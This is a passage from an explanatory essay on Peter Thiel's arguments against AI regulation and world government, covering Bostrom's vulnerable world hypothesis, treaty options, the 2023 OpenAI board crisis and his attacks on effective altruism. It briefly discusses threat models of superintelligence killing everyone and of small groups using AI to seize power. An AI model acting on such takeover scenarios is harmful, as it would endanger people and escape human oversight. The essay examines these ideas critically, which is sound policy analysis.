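AI is harder to inspect than missiles, because a finished model is a file that anyone can copy. The large training runs that MIRI wants to halt are easier to detect, because they need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Thiel pointed out in 2021 that only two companies, one in Taiwan and one in South Korea, made the most advanced chips, and that America could do more to block China on chips than China could do in return. A treaty could use that bottleneck, but it would do much less about small programs inside drones. Hale says the encyclical asks above all for limits on the battlefield, so Thiel's argument is stronger against the pope's main request than against MIRI's.

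Xi Jinping called for global AI governance in July 2026, within weeks of the Aspen panel, which is some evidence that Beijing would at least discuss restraint. There are reasons to doubt his sincerity, since a country that is behind gains from any limit on the country ahead, whether or not it believes in the danger, and a speech is not binding. But if Thiel is right that the party fears losing control, Xi has a motive to mean it. A better test would be whether China lets foreign inspectors into its data centres. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, admits that China is the hardest problem for the slowdown he has proposed. Thiel agrees that China is a difficulty, but he and Amodei disagree about whether it is a reason to stop trying.

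Thiel also objects to restraint that binds both sides. He told Rogan that a proposal to govern computing power worldwide "sounds even worse" than the dangers it was meant to prevent. He had argued in 2007 that a ban would be either one-sided or tyrannical. That view rules out almost every kind of restraint on AI, unless rivals can check each other without a common ruler, as they did in 1987.

### Control by AI and control of AI

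In 2018 Thiel warned that AI would serve central control. By 2025 he was warning that regulating AI would lead to central control. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reported that in Nashville in October 2026 he presented regulation as a step towards a "one world government". Taken as slogans, the two warnings seem to call for opposite policies.

These views fit together if he most fears a single centre of power. In the 2019 talk he defended the big American technology companies, despite their size, because he thought the most likely alternative was Chinese, larger and more centralised. On this view, two rival centres are better than one, and a world regulator would be the worst case. It would have to monitor powerful computers everywhere to enforce a ban, and AI would make that monitoring easier, so the 2018 claim would be a reason to fear the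 regulator.

But it is also a reason to fear the technology. If AI strengthens whoever holds the data, faster progress will strengthen governments and large companies in every country, and competition between Washington and Beijing will not protect citizens from either. Thiel used to acknowledge this problem. In 2021 he gave what he called his "luddite answer" to the Chinese company Huawei's lead in 5G mobile networks, saying that the technology was overrated and the West could roll it out a little more slowly. In January 2020 he had told Robinson that Europeans could see only three futures: Islamic law, Chinese communist AI and the green movement. If those were the only choices, he said, "I'll go with Greta". He was explaining why the greens were popular, but he did rank Thunberg above an AI surveillance state. Five years later he used her as one of his two examples of what the Antichrist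 would be like.

The meaning of "AI" also changed over this period. In 2018 and 2019 Thiel was mostly talking about face recognition and data analysis, while the advocates he attacked in 2025 want to stop the building of superintelligence. The two concerns call for different laws. A national parliament can forbid its own police to track faces in the street, or limit the data that a ministry may combine, without inspecting computers abroad or needing a world authority to enforce the law. Such a law would address much of Thiel's 2018 warning about governments at home.

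## The argument about world government: Oxford 2023 and Stanford 2024

Thiel had said in 2007 that only a totalitarian world-state could enforce a ban on dangerous technologies, but he had not explained why it would have to be totalitarian. From late 2022 he took much of his explanation from a paper by Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who, like Thiel, had spoken at the first Singularity Summit. Bostrom had argued that humanity might survive certain inventions only with far more policing and a working system of global governance. Thiel treated this as an admission that fear of technology leads to such a state. His argument needs no religious premise, though he later recast it as a warning about the Antichrist in lectures that Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) called "surprisingly libertarian".

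### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom put this down to luck, since people have not been especially careful. Because people cannot un-invent a technology, their strategy amounts to hoping that the urn contains no black ball.

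In Bostrom's main example, nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. The discoverer could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea, and no government could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from circulation. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that would mean more than 8,000 people willing and able to destroy a city.

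The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this case. If technological development continues, it says, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom meant anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

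- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- States have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, above all where their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

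Bostrom distinguished four ways in which a technology could bring disaster under these conditions.

| Type | How the harm comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear stand-off in which whoever strikes first survives |
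| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that careful people miss | A physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter |

AI is a small part of the paper. Bostrom named it among the technologies that might produce a type 2a disaster, and in a note he described a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer must launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to a more reckless competitor.

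### What Bostrom thought of the remedies

Under the hypothesis, disaster follows only if technology keeps developing and the three features persist, so changing any one of these four conditions might prevent it. Bostrom presented these remedies as things one could "theoretically" consider, then judged each.

1. Restrict technological development. Bostrom thought a general halt unrealistic, and so costly that it would be an existential catastrophe in its own right, which he called "permanent stagnation". He did favour slowing the most dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones.
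2. Change people's motives, so that the world no longer holds a large population with the usual human variety of them. He expected little from this, since one determined destroyer may be enough. By his rough estimate, halving the number of such people would cut the risk from them by only 5 or 10 per cent.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing, to stop the lone attackers whom no punishment deters.
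4. Establish effective global governance, to stop states from striking first, racing, or leaving the costly work to others.

Bostrom concluded that the third and fourth remedies together would protect against most black balls, and that general protection would require both. He illustrated the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI programs interpret the feed, and "freedom officers" step in when something looks suspicious. He calculated that the system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The names are plainly ironic, but he argued seriously that governments might have to build such a system before they knew of any black ball, because it would take years to build and the warning before a catastrophe might last only days or hours.

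The paper also contains much of the case against its own remedies. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thought nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He offered it as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and said an overall judgment would have to weigh other reasons he had not discussed. He warned that a surveillance system kept on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and that if a bad ideology or special interest captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". The powers he had in mind covered only acts that a very large majority condemns and disputes that could devastate civilisation. He suggested starting with partial measures, such as introducing background checks in certain laboratories and limiting DNA manufacture to a few closely watched suppliers.

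Bostrom wrote that, as far as the hypothesis goes, the rise of a single superpower able to impose its will on everyone in an emergency would be good enough, even if it acted illegitimately. Thiel therefore did not invent the connection between safety and domination, although Bostrom was stating what his premises imply and did not recommend such a superpower.

### How Thiel used the paper at Oxford

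Thiel had already read the four remedies aloud at Stanford in November 2022, as things people must do to make the world less vulnerable. He said academics like Bostrom interested him only as mouthpieces for the spirit of the age. He repeated the argument when he opened the Oxford Union's bicentenary year on 16 January 2023. Cherwell's *Peter Thiel bashes “Greta and the autistic children’s crusade” at Oxford Union* (2023) reported that he called stagnation the greatest crisis of the time and blamed it on universities, environmentalism and the establishment.

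Thiel called his position "anti-anti-anti-anti-classical liberalism" and built the speech as a series of objections, each answering the one before. WORLD's *A remarkable word of warning*, an admiring summary by the economist Jerry Bowyer, sets out the sequence. Thiel argued that campus politics had ruined the humanities. To the objection that perhaps only science matters, he answered that science outside computing has stalled. The next objection was that perhaps the stall is a good thing, since more science might kill us, and here he brought in Thunberg, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. His last answer was that a power strong enough to guarantee everyone's safety would be worse than the dangers it guarded against.

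In the passage that New Savanna transcribed, Thiel said that around 2003 people already had misgivings about biotechnology, rockets and nuclear power, but not yet about AI. He therefore saw the Singularity Institute's change of heart about AI as the final stage of a retreat from science that had begun decades earlier.

A poster in *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, a forum discussion, complained that Thiel had "grossly misquoted" Bostrom and had offered no argument about AI risk itself. The first complaint is fair in one important respect. Thiel turned a list of logical possibilities into a single programme, and so presented Bostrom as an advocate of two remedies that he had mostly rejected. The two men agree about general stagnation, which Bostrom counted as a catastrophe. But correcting the error does not refute Thiel's argument, because Bostrom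 did say that general protection needs both close surveillance everywhere and an institution that can compel any state.

According to agoat4zazzie, Thiel told his Oxford questioners that he wanted a future that was "not dystopian, not Luddite" and led to neither Armageddon nor a "totalitarian lockdown". He did not say what policy on dangerous technology would bring about that future.

### The fuller version at Stanford

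Thiel made the fullest secular version of the argument in an interview with Peter Robinson, which the Hoover Institution (2024), a research centre at Stanford, recorded on 8 October 2024. He repeated his view that the effective altruists were winning the argument over AI. He also said that what frightened him was that there was "some truth" to each of the fears about nuclear war, engineered germs, AI-guided weapons and environmental damage.

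Thiel complained that the people who worry about such risks are "not apocalyptic enough". Each talks about only one danger, such as nuclear weapons or, in Thunberg's case, the climate. He wanted to put them all in a room and make them fight over which risks matter most. He would add the risk of a totalitarian one-world government, which he considered as big as the technological risks. Once people have such a government, he said, "you can't reverse it". It is also the implicit solution to all the other dangers, because each seems to call for an authority that can stop a technology everywhere.

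In the second part, which The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II* (2024) dates to 7 December, Thiel gave the explanation that was missing in 2007. He said a world state's power would be unchecked because there would be "no outside left". He used taxes as an example. Americans who dislike Californian taxes can move to Texas or Florida, which limits what California can charge. Nobody could move away from a world state, which he compared to "East Germany with no escape". He added that it would have to monitor "every keystroke everywhere" to stop people from building dangerous AI.

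Exit is one of several restraints on governments, though losing it would be serious. Americans owe federal income tax even if they live abroad, so few of them can escape it by moving, but elections and courts still limit how much the government taxes them. Thiel would have to show that these other limits would also fail in a world state. The loss of exit is a stronger argument that a bad world state would be permanent. People who live under a bad government can see from other countries that life could be different, and they sometimes get help from abroad. They would have no such examples or help in a world state. Bostrom made the same point when he wrote that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

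Thiel also objected to how others had framed the choice. American nuclear scientists made a short film in 1946 with the slogan "one world or none". He said that the slogan presents these as the only two options, and since nobody wants no world, everyone must choose one world. If people saw both options as bad, they would look for a third. Robinson illustrated the one-world option with a sentence from Bostrom, but according to the Hoover Institution transcript he left out the word "reliably". Bostrom had written that effective global governance is needed to "reliably" solve problems of international coordination. Without that word, the sentence seems to mean that separate states never solve such problems, which Bostrom did not believe.

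### Is nobody worried about tyranny?

Thiel told Robinson that people should worry about both dangers, but "way more" about the world state, because no one is worried about it. Effective altruists reason similarly when they favour neglected causes, where an extra researcher or dollar can achieve more. That is a sound rule for deciding what to work on next, but it doesn't measure how likely a danger is. A society could also follow it by paying for research on tyranny while also regulating AI.

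The premise is also wrong about the people Thiel was criticising, whose definition of existential risk already covers a world tyranny that nobody can overthrow. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume edited by Bostrom and the physicist Milan Ćirković, includes Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and a chapter called "The Totalitarian Threat" by the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan. In a November 2023 interview with the British magazine UnHerd, Bostrom discussed how advanced AI could make a permanent global tyranny possible, according to a summary in the Longterm Wiki. Thiel's point applies better to politicians and the public, who hear far more about extinction than about permanent tyranny.

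When Tyler Cowen interviewed Thiel for Conversations with Tyler in February 2024, he doubted that a world state was likely. He thought a collapse into disorder was the much greater risk, and found it hard to imagine any single power ruling even much of the Middle East. Thiel replied that he would have agreed just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that little terrorism had followed. Instead, he said, there was the Patriot Act, close tracking of money, and a world in which it is hard even to have an illegal Swiss bank account.

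These examples show that states have grown better at watching people and that the United States can make foreign banks cooperate, but not that states are merging into one. Thiel himself has predicted that America and China will stay closely matched for a long time, which would make a world government unlikely during that period. He told Cowen that the question was not "really empirical" and that anyone who got him to name the variables to watch would have won half the argument.

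### An illustration with invented numbers

Some made-up figures illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the yearly chance of a technological catastrophe is 0.2 per cent without strong global governance and 0.05 per cent with it. Without it, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 years is 0.998 to the power of 100, or about 82 per cent, which leaves an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe. With it, the same calculation gives about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe over the century.

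Governance may also produce a permanent tyranny. Suppose this would be exactly as bad as a catastrophe. If the chance of tyranny is *t*, the chance of avoiding both disasters is (1 − *t*) × 0.951 with governance, compared with 0.819 without it. The two are equal when *t* is about 14 per cent, so on these assumptions governance is the better choice if its chance of producing tyranny is below that. This threshold changes considerably under different assumptions.

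| Assumption changed | Break-even chance of tyranny |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Tyranny is twice as bad as catastrophe | 7% |
| Tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe | 29% |
| Governance cuts the yearly risk only to 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Tyranny has a 5% chance even without global governance | 18% |
| Both yearly risks are ten times smaller | 1.5% |

Thiel has said he finds a world tyranny "at least as scary" as the other risks, which would put the break-even point at 14 per cent or lower. He also suggested to Robinson that a world state might fail at its task, so that "the AI still goes mad". This would make governance less useful and lower the break-even point further. Bostrom, however, argued that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. If so, refusing governance now also carries some risk of tyranny, as in the fifth row.

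The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk stays the same for a century. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020), a libertarian like Thiel, argued that it would rise. If technology keeps growing more powerful and efficient, he wrote, the logical end point is that a single person can cheaply and easily destroy everything. On his view, a rational person would accept a higher chance of tyranny as the danger of doing nothing grows.

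Thiel told Robinson that such risks are hard to measure because "we only have one world". This is true, but he still ranks one of them above the others, which requires some assumption about the odds. In his 2008 chapter, Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He would raise this to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall. These are one economist's guesses over a much longer period than a century, but they suggest that Thiel could be right to fear a world state and wrong to extend that fear to cooperation between independent countries.

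A treaty between such countries might work only moderately well, halving the yearly risk from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, and carry a 1 per cent chance of leading to tyranny. The total chance of either disaster over a century would then be about 10 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if nobody did anything and about 14 per cent under strong governance with a 10 per cent chance of tyranny. Thiel's choice between two monsters leaves out the weaker arrangement, which has the lowest total risk in this example.

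### Regulation without a world state

Haydn Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made the practical case for such middle options in *There’s no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023), a Vox article replying to the Oxford speech. He said people in his field want to speed up safe and defensive technology relative to the harmful kind, not only to slow technology down, and gave cleaner steel, faster vaccine production and research into how AI systems work as examples. He also listed domestic rules, such as stricter safety in biological laboratories and tests for high-risk AI systems, and international agreements, such as the Paris climate accord and nuclear arms control.

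None of this requires a world government. But Belfield spent more of the article on Thiel's libertarianism and his land in New Zealand than on the danger of tyranny, and he did not discuss what to do about a country that refuses to join an agreement. One of his examples has also become less convincing, because speeding up only the safe part of a technology is harder than it sounds. He described Anthropic as a company trying to speed up AI safety research, and it has since become one of the leading builders of powerful AI.

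History offers some support for his third proposal. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and Bostrom partly credited treaties and other efforts to limit their spread. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Each government enforced the ban at home, and no world police force enforces either the protocol or the nuclear treaties.

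Treaties also fail. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Bostrom was pessimistic for this reason, pointing out that decades of effort had brought only limited nuclear disarmament, although everyone knew the danger, and that one reluctant country can hold up an agreement for years.

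How much surveillance a treaty needs depends on how many failures the world can survive. A nuclear treaty is still well worth having if one country evades it every decade or two. A treaty against a germ that could kill billions after a single release would have to work every time, and in that case Bostrom's reasoning leads to surveillance of everybody. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence is like the germ, since one such machine anywhere would be enough to kill everyone. But as long as building one takes huge data centres, inspectors could watch those buildings without monitoring everyone's computer use. This would become harder if better chips and methods let smaller groups do the same work, because inspectors would have to check more and smaller machines. Thiel's picture of total monitoring poorly describes what a treaty would need at first, but it could become more accurate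 over the years.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay entered in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, offers a secular argument for Thiel's position. It objects that Bostrom confused a government able to reduce risk with one that would actually do so. Rulers, it argues, want above all to stay in power. A world state would therefore have reason to seek out the dangerous technologies Bostrom calls black balls and to stop others from developing defences, since terrible weapons and better surveillance would help it keep control. Bostrom mentioned that special interests might capture a world government, but he proposed no way to keep one loyal to its purpose. The objection is strong against a single authority with its own weapons, but much weaker against a treaty whose members keep their own armies and can leave.

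Thiel accepts agreements of that kind in trade. He told Robinson that ending globalisation altogether was hardly possible, and that countries should perhaps have trade treaties if their negotiators do not believe in free trade and hold out for good terms. He gave no reason why people who distrust world government could not negotiate an AI treaty in the same way.

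## The 2023 warning to Sam Altman and the case against effective altruism

In mid-November 2023, ten months after his Oxford speech, Thiel had dinner in Los Angeles with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Thiel had mentored Altman and had pledged money to OpenAI when it started in 2015. Keach Hagey described the dinner in an excerpt from *The Optimist* that The Wall Street Journal published in March 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the excerpt, *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, Thiel said that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff". He was warning Altman about effective altruism, which he treated as the movement spreading Yudkowsky's ideas.

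Altman was not worried that AI safety people would take over. He pointed to Elon Musk, who had long warned about AI and had left OpenAI in 2018. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November, within days of the dinner.

Whether Thiel was right depends on why the board acted. The timing of his warning makes him look prescient, but Hagey's account of it appeared 16 months later, when the outcome was already known.

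### Why the board dismissed Altman

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, with a duty to humanity rather than to investors. Four of the six directors decided to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner of CSET; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora. They said little publicly except that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. The Decoder reports that they kept their explanation short to protect their sources.

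Those sources were Sutskever himself and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had collected evidence about Altman for months. They alleged that he had played employees against each other and bypassed safety procedures. He had also reportedly given the board wrong information around the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model and had not been open about his private control of OpenAI's start-up fund. Toner gave her own account the following May. One of her complaints, "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", appeared in the headline of *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024).

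A director with no opinion about superintelligence could dismiss a chief executive for any of this. But two of the four directors had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of one of the movement's main charities. A director who thinks AI might kill everyone has more reason than most to insist on honest answers about safety. The New York Times also reported that when executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Few company directors would say that, although OpenAI's founders had written the mission she was citing.

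The staff's reaction is harder to reconcile with Thiel's warning. Sutskever had expected them to welcome the change. Instead, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever himself and Murati, signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back. If Yudkowsky had won over half the company, many of them should have sided with the board. The employees were also about to sell shares at a high price, so their signatures don't prove that they were untroubled by AI. But the letter does suggest that any influence Yudkowsky had on them was too weak to turn them against Altman.

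Opponents of AI safety advocacy quickly blamed it for Altman's dismissal. Fortune (2023) reported two days after the dismissal that the investor Marc Andreessen had reposted a thread that began with Matt Parlmer, the head of a manufacturing company. Parlmer told "doomer people" that they had "shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt". Neither man could have known much about the board's reasons by then.

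Hagey's reporting did not settle the dispute. According to The Decoder, it added weight to the view that safety concerns were central to the dismissal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and is worried about AI, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *OpenAI #12*. He called blaming effective altruism a "false narrative", spread largely by Altman's allies and helped by the movement's bad press. Both readings can be partly right, because the directors' complaints about safety were mostly complaints about being misled. The evidence points to a dispute over honesty at a company whose product some directors considered dangerous, rather than a takeover by followers of Yudkowsky.

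### From half of OpenAI to much of the industry

Thiel made most of his known remarks about the movement in the three years after the dinner.

| Date | Occasion | What Thiel said | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Dinner with Altman | Yudkowsky has "programmed" half of OpenAI | Capture of institutions |
| February 2024 | Interview with Tyler Cowen | Effective altruists resemble Calvinists | Distrust of human reason |
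| August 2024 | Joe Rogan's podcast | He dislikes effective altruists, but they are winning | Hostility to technology |
| October 2024 | Interview with Peter Robinson | The Antichrist may present himself as an effective altruist | False modesty about power |
| September 2025 | San Francisco lectures | He told Musk to quit the Giving Pledge | Centralised giving |
| September or October 2026 | Nashville lectures | The movement has "brainwashed" many AI workers | Capture of institutions |

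Tuddenham, relying on recordings that Politico obtained, reported that Thiel told a closed audience in Nashville that the ideology "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". The remark extends the warning Altman received about one company to a whole industry.

There is good evidence that effective altruists have influence in the field. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky joined the board as part of the arrangement. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start CSET, where Toner works. Seven OpenAI employees left over safety concerns and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, the MIRI donor, led its first large round of investment, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of the richest effective altruists, invested about $500 million the next year. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, later joined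 the company. Social and financial ties do not establish shared belief, however, and Amodei has said that she does not identify with the term "effective altruism".

"Brainwashed" is a claim about how people came to their beliefs, and evidence about money cannot prove it. Someone who works on AI and fears it may have been persuaded by an argument or by what the systems do. Thiel himself said in 2024 that the effective altruists had the better of the debate, which is hard to square with the claim that they win converts by brainwashing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and according to Tuddenham both Altman and Musk publicly backed him. Loyalty to effective altruism is unlikely to explain the support of Altman, whom Thiel had tried to warn, because the board that removed him in 2023 had included effective altruists.

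Yudkowsky's influence has also been stranger than Thiel's warning implied. In February 2023 Altman wrote that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Some of the people Yudkowsky "programmed" came to believe from him that superintelligence was possible, and set out to build it.

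### The Antichrist as a philanthropist

Thiel's best-known line about the movement comes from the second part of his conversation with Robinson. Robinson had cited René Girard's remark that the Antichrist boasts of bringing the peace and tolerance that Christianity promised but failed to deliver. According to the Hoover Institution transcript, Thiel answered that the Antichrist probably presents himself as a great humanitarian and "an extremely great philanthropist, as an effective altruist".

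In the same conversation, Thiel said that the Antichrist imitates Christ and seems at first to be "hyper Christian". He preferred the version in a 1900 tale by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist believes in God but at heart prefers himself. Solovyov's Antichrist is a philanthropic, vegetarian ruler who bans experiments on live animals, so it is easy to see why he reminded Thiel of effective altruists, many of whom campaign against factory farming.

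Thiel then added a qualification that people who quote the remark tend to leave out. He said that such good works "are not simply anti-Christian" and go wrong when people tie them too closely to state power. His example was the Good Samaritan, who in Christ's parable helps a wounded stranger from another people. Thiel thinks that acting like the Samaritan is good but that forcing everyone to do so, in a world without borders, produces something close to the opposite.

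Most effective altruists pass that test. Peter Singer's drowning child is a modern version of the Samaritan's case, and nobody compels a donor to buy bed nets. The objection applies only to those who seek new laws, and not to all of them. A law against building a dangerous machine, like a law against drunk driving, stops people from putting others at risk. It does not force anyone to be generous. Thiel can still object that the law would need a powerful enforcer, but that is his argument about world government, not an argument about altruism.

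The remark's claim about false modesty is hard to test, because a sincere benefactor and a fraudulent one look alike until one of them has power. Effective altruism does provide an example in Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, drove a modest car and promised to give away nearly everything he earned. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud over billions of dollars of customers' money. In messages to a Vox reporter just after the collapse, he described much of his public talk about ethics as a game people play to be liked.

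A run on FTX, followed by lawyers and a court, exposed Sam Bankman-Fried. Thiel fears that a world state would lack outside checks like these, which is a reason to insist on them for charities and AI companies too. Bankman-Fried's case does not show that the thousands of people who gave away a tenth of ordinary salaries were seeking power.

### Musk and the Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Musk signed in 2012. In September 2025 Thiel told his San Francisco audience that he had recently urged Musk to withdraw, because the money would go "to left-wing nonprofits that will be chosen by Bill Gates". Dastin (2025) reported the story from recordings and transcripts in *Peter Thiel in talk on 'Antichrist' says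 he told Elon Musk*, and neither Musk nor Gates confirmed it.

Thiel had looked up Musk's chance of dying within a year in actuarial tables and told him that it was equivalent to giving Gates $1.4 billion. Multiplying the chance of death by the money that would change hands gives a figure like this, for example 0.7 per cent of $200 billion. Effective altruists also multiply probabilities by stakes when they reason about extinction.

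The calculation is weak in its assumption about who would receive the money. Signers choose their own causes, so Gates would distribute Musk's money only if Musk left it to him or to people who follow his lead. Musk could honour the pledge by endowing a rocket laboratory. If he dislikes the nonprofits that Gates supports, the simplest remedy is to name other recipients in his will.

The pledge is not an effective altruist project either. Signers do not commit to comparing charities or measuring results, and many effective altruists agree with Thiel that most large-scale giving is badly spent. The two overlap mainly in their donors. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, signed with his wife, Cari Tuna, and Bankman-Fried signed five months before FTX failed.

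Those two donors are a better argument against centralised giving than Gates is. By 2022 much of the money for AI safety research came from one or the other. When FTX collapsed, the staff of its main charitable fund resigned and warned that they probably could not honour many of the grants they had promised. A field that depends on two donors is fragile, and researchers who need the same few grant-makers have a reason not to contradict them.

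However, Thiel does not propose spreading the money more widely. He told the San Francisco audience that great fortunes could help hold back an Antichrist if tax and sanctions authorities did not seize them first. In the same lectures, he said that wealth may now be the fastest route to power, and noted that Gates was a billionaire at 31. If he is right on both points, keeping great wealth in private hands is risky, because it could help or hinder an Antichrist depending on which billionaires turn out to be good.

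Thiel has continued to campaign against the Giving Pledge. *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him calling it a "fake Boomer club" and saying that he has "gently encouraged" signers to withdraw. A newspaper passage quoted in a forum thread with the same title (2026) puts the number he has approached at around a dozen. Of the more than 250 signers, only four joined in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The decline seems to have begun too early for Thiel to have caused it, and the number of new signers rose in the year he spoke to Musk. Taryn Jensen, who was running the pledge, replied that debate about philanthropy was welcome and that many signers had already met their commitments.

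### What he thinks they are winning

Thiel conceded ground to effective altruists in two 2024 interviews, giving different reasons in each. With Rogan, he talked mainly about persuasion. He said that when technology companies promise a wonderful future, it is more plausible that they will cut corners than do everything right, and he credited effective altruists with making that argument. According to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he also thought that the industry was doing a bad job of telling ordinary people what they would gain from AI, and that the public would shut it down if the best story on offer was that people were headed for the glue factory.

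With Robinson he came closer to saying that they were right. He judged that, "as a debate", the side that says AI has many "dangerous corner cases" and calls for care had won. But according to the Hoover Institution transcript, he dismissed the idea of a godlike intelligence as "transhumanist nonsense" and spoke instead of autonomous drones and weapons that favour whoever strikes first. The argument he credited was therefore more modest than theirs.

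He calls them hostile to technology because of the regulation he expects to follow. He told Rogan that people worry about Dr Strangelove, the mad bomb-builder in Stanley Kubrick's film, and overlook Greta Thunberg, whose counterpart in AI would be "surprisingly powerful". When Rogan objected that government agencies regulate badly, Thiel replied that they are good at stopping things, and blamed drug regulators for the lack of progress against dementia. He thought software had escaped regulation because what happened on the internet mostly stayed there, and that AI would lose this protection once it began to act on the physical world.

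This is a reasonable account of how regulation spreads, and it describes MIRI's present aims fairly well, but it describes the rest of the movement poorly. People with ties to effective altruism helped to fund OpenAI and Anthropic, and many of them work there on the most capable systems in the world. Within AI safety, the more common complaint is that they sped the technology up. The charge is also hard to reconcile with the one about capture, because if people who hate technology had taken over much of the AI industry, it would be unlikely to have moved so fast.

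### How effective altruists have answered

The LessWrong author who transcribed the Rogan interview took Thiel's concession as good news. He wrote that winning arguments was the main way he wanted to change the world, and praised Thiel for arguing honestly against racing China despite having investments in AI. He compared himself to the man in an old joke who reads his enemies' newspaper because they claim his side controls everything.

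The fullest answer on the movement's own forum is an exposition that declines to take sides. Its author sent Thiel a draft and heard nothing back. It reduces his case to five steps:

1. The Antichrist will promise peace and safety while creating a stagnant global state.
2. AI is the only technology that looks likely to end stagnation.
3. The Antichrist will therefore try to slow and regulate AI in the name of safety.
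4. Effective altruists want to slow and regulate AI in the name of safety.
5. Effective altruists are therefore the Antichrist.

The last step does not follow, because people with good motives could ask for the same powers. At most, the first four steps give a reason to watch people who ask for them. The same author's secular version of the argument is roughly that would-be tyrants often exaggerate threats to justify the sacrifices they demand, so people should be suspicious when someone demands a great sacrifice to avert a danger that is not very large. This version is much stronger, but it depends on the size of the danger, which effective altruists reply that Thiel rarely discusses in detail. One complained that he attacks the movement's mood and political leanings without saying which technical claims he thinks are false.

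They also dispute his reading of scripture. Thiel takes "peace and safety" in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians as the Antichrist's slogan. On the usual reading, the people who say those words are complacent, and disaster surprises them. The verse can then apply to the AI industry's optimists, as the people offering false comfort, rather than to the effective altruists who warn about AI.

Some effective altruists share Thiel's worry about concentrated power. Forethought, a research group with roots in the movement, published a report in 2025 on how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, argued the same year that several popular safety proposals would concentrate control and stifle the open experimentation that helps societies correct their mistakes. She still considers losing control of AI a serious danger, but she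 wants safety measures that avoid these effects, such as better ways to detect and withstand harm. Her essay, which does not claim that anyone was brainwashed, comes closer to Thiel's concern about centralisation than anything else in the movement's debates.

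## The 2025 New York Times interview: stagnation as the greater danger

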